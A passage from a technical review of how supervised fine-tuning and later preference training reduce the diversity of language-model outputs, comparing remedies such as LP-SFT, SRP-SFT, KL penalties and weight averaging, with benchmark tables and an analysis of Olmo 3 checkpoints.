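The alternatives could keep their relative probabilities and still become extremely unlikely. To check for this, the researchers counted how many alternatives with a probability of at least 5% in the base model fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning. The share was 3.7% to 13.3% with cross-entropy, about 70% with DFT, and 0.8% to 1.8% with LP-SFT.

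They fine-tuned three models on UltraFeedback, the general instruction dataset used in several earlier experiments.

| Model | Training | MATH-500: pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | HumanEval+: pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Cross-entropy | 38.7 | 79.2 | 62.3 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | LP-SFT | 50.2 | 83.4 | 69.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Cross-entropy | 45.2 | 81.0 | 64.9 | 86.8 |
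| Qwen3-14B | LP-SFT | 54.7 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cross-entropy | 10.8 | 45.8 | 33.1 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LP-SFT | 9.4 | 42.0 | 29.8 | 57.8 |

The Qwen models improved on both single and repeated attempts. Llama got worse on all four measures, but LP-SFT still had the higher overall average because of its results on another programming test and MMLU. The researchers suggest that stronger base models have more reliable alternatives to preserve.

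Much of LP-SFT's benefit is that it harms the base model's performance less than cross-entropy does. Training Qwen3-14B on a mixture of mathematics, code and general instructions reduced its MATH-500 pass@1 from 69.5% to 51.6% with cross-entropy and to 64.2% with LP-SFT. Pass@16 fell from 89.4% to 85.8% with cross-entropy and to 89.2% with LP-SFT. These experiments had no reinforcement-learning stage, so it is unknown whether the gains would remain after one.

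Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who developed a rival method, found similar gains for LP-SFT, which is stronger evidence than results from LP-SFT's own paper. They tested it in the Qwen3-4B-Base experiment from the previous section, where GEM did badly. LP-SFT scored 49.6% on MATH-500 at pass@1 and 77.5% at pass@4, compared with 28.0% and 54.9% for cross-entropy, and it beat cross-entropy in all three training runs.

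Their own method, SRP-SFT, changes what counts as an error. LP-SFT penalises a model for strengthening the base model's preference for "complete" over "use" as well as for weakening it. SRP-SFT penalises only weakening. For each pair where the base model prefers token $i$ to token $j$, the penalty is

$$\max\left(0,\; \rho\,\Delta^{\text{base}}_{ij} - \Delta_{ij}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the difference between the two logits. With $\rho = 1$, MATH-500 rose to 54.6% at pass@1 and 80.5% at pass@4.

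This model's output was less random than LP-SFT's, yet it solved more problems in four attempts (pass@4). Running LP-SFT at a temperature of about 0.91 matched the two models' entropy but closed less than half of the gap in pass@4. The combined score for mathematics and code kept rising until $\rho$ reached 2.5, which requires preferences much stronger than the base model's. So these gains can't come only from preserving the base model's preferences, and the higher pass@4 here isn't evidence that the model kept a wider range of approaches.

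### A penalty for leaving the base model

A more familiar way to preserve the base model's behaviour is to add a KL penalty, which grows as the fine-tuned model's distribution moves away from the base model's. If the demonstrators' distribution is $q$ and the base model's is $p_0$, one version of the loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p).$$

Leaving out a constant, this equals $-\sum_k (q_k + \beta p_{0,k}) \log p_k$, which is cross-entropy on a mixture of the two distributions. Its optimum is therefore

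$$p_k^\star = \frac{q_k + \beta p_{0,k}}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the formula sets the training target halfway between the demonstrators' distribution and the base model's at every token, even where the base model is wrong. The fine-tuned model therefore fits the demonstrations less closely.

A KL penalty, one of the baselines tested by Wang, Gu and colleagues, averaged 46.6% on mathematics, 1.9 points below plain cross-entropy. Token entropy hardly changed (0.30 nats against 0.31), which isn't surprising because the base model's was only 0.15. Each step took about 16% longer (50.2 seconds against 43.2) because a second model has to process every example. LP-SFT avoids most of this extra time by running the base model over the training data once and storing its ten highest logits at each position.

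Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) combines a KL penalty with DFT's weighting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it on HumanEval+, where it scored higher than LP-SFT on single attempts (64.8% vs. 57.9%) but lower over four attempts (77.2% vs. 81.7%). DFT's weighting could explain this pattern, so the result is only weak evidence about the KL penalty itself.

### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

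Averaging weights requires no change to the loss at all. The developer saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, continues training, and then combines the two sets of weights:

$$w = \delta\, w_{\text{early}} + (1-\delta)\, w_{\text{late}}.$$

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, mostly used $\delta = \frac{1}{2}$. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 mathematics examples for ten epochs. During training, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Averaging the final model with the checkpoint saved after the first epoch gave a higher pass@1 than the final model and a higher pass@k than the early checkpoint.

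If a model's logits were linear in its weights, averaging the weights of the early and late models equally would also average their logits. Suppose the early model solves a problem by algebra 70% of the time and by geometry 30%, while the late model uses algebra 99% of the time and geometry 1%. The averaged model would then use algebra about 94% of the time and geometry 6%. Real models aren't linear, so this only roughly explains why averaging restores some of the lost variety.

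A higher temperature was not an adequate substitute. On GSM8K, the researchers sampled ordinary models from throughout training at temperatures up to 1.6, and none reached the final averaged model's pass@k. They explain this with a bound on expected pass@k. If the average error rate on one attempt is $b$ and the variance of the success rate across problems is $v$, then for $k$ of at least 2,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{pass@}k] \le 1 - (b^2 + v)^{k/2}.$$

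A model that always succeeds on some problems and always fails on others has a large $v$. Raising the temperature reduces $v$ but makes individual answers worse, which increases $b$, whereas averaging reduced both.

Reinforcement learning also worked better from the averaged weights, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than it did from the final checkpoint or from an early checkpoint chosen for its high pass@4. The variety itself may not have lasted, however. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified problem with several equally good strategies, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms converge to a single strategy unless they include a KL penalty.

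The method adds almost no overhead, since the developer stores one more checkpoint and runs a single model at the end. However, the early checkpoint has already been through a full pass of SFT, so averaging can't bring back what that pass removed. Ten passes is also a lot of repetition, and the method may do much less for a developer who trains for only one. The researchers didn't measure how well the averaged model fitted held-out demonstrations, so its effect on reference loss is unknown.

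### Whose alternatives survive

The table uses the first section's example of prose, lists and imagined interviews. It shows the result of unlimited training with a KL penalty and with LP-SFT, each with a weight of 1, assuming that a single token determines the format and the base model has only these three options.

| Distribution | Prose/lists/interviews | Loss against the demonstrators (bits) |
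|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 80/20/0 | 0.72 |
| Base model | 50/30/20 | 1.15 |
| KL penalty | 65/25/10 | 0.90 |
| LP-SFT | 76/16/8 | 0.85 |

LP-SFT comes closer to the demonstrators overall, but it makes lists rarer than they are in either the demonstrations or the base model. Whenever a demonstration uses prose, the method has to keep lists and interviews in the base model's ratio of 3:2. Interviews, which none of the demonstrators used, therefore survive partly at the expense of lists, which a minority of them used.

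The methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty can miss choices where that uncertainty is low but the demonstrators differ. If the base model writes prose 98% of the time, the choice of format has an entropy of only 0.1 nats. CurioSFT would hardly flatten the distribution and SED-SFT would skip it, even though a fifth of the demonstrators write lists. With one response per prompt, neither rule would stop the model from memorising prose for some prompts and lists for others.

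None of the experiments would have detected these errors, because nearly all tested mathematics, code or factual knowledge. UltraFeedback contains general requests, but the researchers who trained on it didn't measure whether answers stayed varied. No study compared a model's proportions with those of its demonstrators. A developer who wants to keep the demonstrators' spread of answers could combine one of these losses with several responses per prompt or with writers' tags, which supply the missing information, but these papers don't test that combination.

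## Checking whether the variety survives later training

Most assistants go through further training after SFT, usually preference training on pairs of answers, reinforcement learning or both. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the reward in such training does not measure diversity, which is why developers commonly add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A method that preserves variety during SFT may therefore make little difference to the model people use.

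The KL penalty gives only partial protection. If training maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the SFT model, the best distribution it can reach is

$$p^\star(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose standard SFT gives a 95/5 split between prose and lists, a remedy restores the demonstrators' 80/20, and the reward for prose is $2\beta$ higher than for lists. Preference training then multiplies the odds of prose by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The standard model ends at 99.3/0.7 and the remedied one at 96.7/3.3. Lists are still more than four times as common with the remedy as without it, but the gain has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 2.6. If the reward were the same for both formats, the whole gain would survive.

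### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

Karouzos and colleagues, whose measurements on stories and mathematics appeared earlier, traced 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share a base model:

- Think, the reasoning lineage, had SFT on about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, then reinforcement learning.
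- Instruct went through the same three stages. Its SFT used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning text, from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero had reinforcement learning only, in six versions with different rewards.

The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from news summaries to stories. They removed the reasoning text and measured the variety of the final answers by wording, embedding distance, effective number of modes (the Vendi Score) and logical disagreement. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

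| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Averaged across tasks, nearly all of the reasoning lineage's loss of variety came at SFT, while DPO caused much more loss in the instruction lineage. These averages are misleading for open-ended tasks, where SFT caused the largest loss in both lineages. Most of the DPO loss in the Instruct models came from news summaries, mathematics, factual questions and predicting what a program prints.

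| Embedding distance | Base | Think: SFT | DPO | Final | Instruct: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.154 | 0.173 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| General requests (Alpaca) | 0.319 | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
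| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |

Averaged over the first four rows, SFT removed about 60% of the base model's distance in Think and 56% in Instruct. DPO removed another 5% in Think and 10% in Instruct. In these models, a remedy applied during SFT therefore has a large loss to reduce.

RL-Zero kept its variety mainly because it changed the base model so little. A judge model preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, while it preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models more than 97% of the time.

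The metrics also give conflicting results in places. On contested topics, both final models had an embedding distance of about 0.09, but Think's answers contradicted one another more often than they agreed, and Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether Think was expressing several real positions or was just incoherent.

### Removing the reasoning text

Think models reason before they answer, and this format might itself reduce the variety of their answers. To test this, the researchers started each response with an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer directly. The table shows the effect on the final Think model. Quality is the share of comparisons the model won, against reference summaries in the first three rows and against the base model in the last two.

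| Task | Distance, with → without reasoning | Base model | Quality (%), with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.161 → 0.323 | 0.353 | 38.2 → 12.5 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.091 → 0.220 | 0.279 | 97.8 → 49.6 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.092 → 0.167 | 0.451 | 96.0 → 73.9 |
| Stories | 0.199 → 0.245 | 0.540 | 97.3 → 93.3 |
| Contested topics | 0.091 → 0.102 | 0.408 | 93.7 → 88.6 |

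Removing the Think models' reasoning closed 84% of the diversity gap with the base model on summaries of Reddit posts, which contradicts the paper's claim that diversity did not recover on any task. Quality fell sharply at the same time, so much of the added variety may just be bad summaries. The paper's conclusion mostly holds for stories and contested topics, where only 13% and 3% of the gap closed. The test can't show how varied a model trained on the same answers without the reasoning would have been, because these models had not been trained to answer without it.

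### What the tracing can establish

Comparing checkpoints shows at which stage of training these particular models lost variety, but it is much weaker evidence about why, because each stage changes both the training method and the data.

Comparing the lineages does not fully solve this. Think and Instruct used the same methods on different data, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, not from the base model. Its variety therefore fell to 38% of the base level after the first round of SFT, rose to 62% after the second, and then fell to 34%. The second round may have restored some variety because its data came from more sources, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest, or because any large change of data would have weakened the habits learned in the first round. The paper also says that Think lost more variety than Instruct at SFT on every task, but its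 tables show the reverse on WildBench and IFEval.

The DPO comparison has a similar problem. The two lineages used different preference pairs, and Instruct had more variety left to lose when DPO began. Either difference could explain its larger drop. The study does show that DPO doesn't always have the same effect, since it increased the variety of the Instruct model's answers on GSM8K.

When choosing a remedy, the result at the end of training matters most. After SFT, Instruct was 24 points ahead of Think on average, but it finished 4 points behind. A developer who stopped measuring after SFT would have picked the wrong lineage.

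Other studies of the Olmo family found that variety was lost at different stages of training. In *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four 32-billion-parameter checkpoints each generated five continuations of the same story openings, mostly from *The New Yorker*. The variance among the five fell to 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, and to between 0.37 and 0.43 times after the later stages. Most of the loss in this study came from preference training. The openings may have limited how far SFT could narrow the continuations, or the larger model may have been trained on different data.

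Variation in style between stories followed a different pattern, falling from about six times the human level in the base model to 0.84 times after SFT and about half after DPO. SFT therefore removed mostly excess variation, while DPO took the model well below the human level. However, the SFT model's distribution of styles was further from that of the human authors than the base model's was. The base model also worked from plain text and the others from a chat template, so the change from the base model to SFT includes the effect of the template.

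Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found that the older OLMo-2-7B lost variety at every stage, from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. They gave a separate base model ten responses to the same prompt and measured how unpredictable the last one was given the other nine. If the responses are alike, the last one is easy to predict. They multiplied this measure by another of how plausible each response is on its own, so that random text wouldn't score well. This correction isn't fully reliable. In one artificial test with Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, scrambled responses scored 0.29 and coherent ones 0.19.

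### Whether gains made at SFT last

To test whether the variety survives later training, researchers could train one model with standard SFT and another with a remedy, give both the same preference training, and compare the variety of their open-ended writing before and after that step. No published study appears to have done this for any remedy in the earlier sections. CurioSFT and SED-SFT kept an advantage after reinforcement learning, but the advantage was in mathematical accuracy.

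*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports the closest test. Models went through SFT on Reddit summaries, news summaries or both, then DPO on the same human preferences about Reddit summaries. The table gives the embedding distance among 16 summaries of the same text, sampled at temperature 1.

| SFT data | After SFT | After DPO |
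|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The Reddit model had by far the most varied output after SFT but lost almost half of that variety during DPO, while the news model lost none. Perhaps DPO has more effect when its pairs resemble the data the model has just trained on. The models' ranking by variety after SFT did not predict their ranking after DPO, and the model trained on a mix of two sources ended with the least variety. None of these datasets was chosen to preserve variety, and a summary leaves much less room for it than a story does. The results therefore show that DPO can reduce variety, but not how much would be lost with a method designed to preserve it.

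*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) tests a method much like the sampled plans described earlier. A language model added keywords to every assistant turn in a set of conversations, and Qwen-2.5-7B then went through SFT and DPO on the annotated text. When the researchers sampled the keywords at one temperature and the answer at another, the model had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than one trained with ordinary SFT and DPO. It is encouraging that the advantage was there after preference training. But the keywords were present in both training stages and when the model was used, so the advantage can't all be attributed to the SFT stage. The reward model that judged quality was also trained on the same preference data.

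*Fixing It in Post* (2025) comes close to the right design but measures performance instead of variety. It applied DPO to Llama models trained on three different SFT mixtures, and the mixture that performed best after SFT also performed best after DPO. Adding a diversity score to an experiment like this would take little compute compared with the training.

### A check at every checkpoint

A developer can run the missing experiment on their own model by training one branch with standard SFT and another with the remedy, then giving both the same later training. At every checkpoint, the developer samples the same number of answers from each branch, using the same open-ended prompts and length limit, at temperature 1 and again at the product's own temperature.

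Running the SFT models with both the plain prompt used for the base model and the chat template separates the effect of training from the effect of the template. All later checkpoints should use the same template.

This table shows the average number of distinct, acceptable answers in ten samples. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Checkpoint | Standard SFT | SFT with a remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
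| Base model, plain prompt | 7.0 | 7.0 | – |
| After SFT, plain prompt | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| After SFT, chat template | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| After DPO, chat template | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| After reinforcement learning, chat template | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

In the standard branch, SFT costs 2.5 answers, the template 0.5, DPO 1.5 and reinforcement learning 0.1. SFT is the largest loss, so a remedy at that stage is worth trying. It works, cutting the SFT loss to 1.0, but DPO then removes 2.4 answers instead of 1.5. The share of the gain that survives is

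$$\frac{2.9 - 2.4}{5.5 - 4.0} = \frac{0.5}{1.5} \approx 33\%.$$

Before acting on a result like this, the developer should repeat at least the SFT and DPO runs with different random seeds, since a final gain of half an answer could be noise. Counting the unacceptable answers from each checkpoint would also help. A remedy can look useless after DPO because the standard branch has caught up in quality, even though the remedied branch still covers more ideas. If the aim is to reproduce the demonstrators' spread, each row should be compared with the proportions in held-out demonstrations, and a drop from the base model's level may be an improvement.

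In this example, DPO causes the largest loss of variety once the SFT remedy is in place, and a stronger remedy would probably leave more variety for DPO to remove. The next change should therefore be to the preference stage. *Diverse Preference Optimization* is one method designed for that stage, and *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that can treat two similarly good answers as a tie instead of ranking one below the other.

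A developer who can't change the later training may still be able to apply less of it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* trains a base model further on varied creative writing, then restores its ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the difference between an existing instruction-tuned model's weights and its base model's:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{inst}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

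The researchers found that the choice of $\lambda$ mattered for keeping the diversity they had gained. The same calculation could scale down a DPO stage, with the SFT model in place of the base model. The developer would measure variety and quality at several values of $\lambda$ to see whether any keeps more of the variety gained in SFT without losing the improvements DPO was meant to bring.
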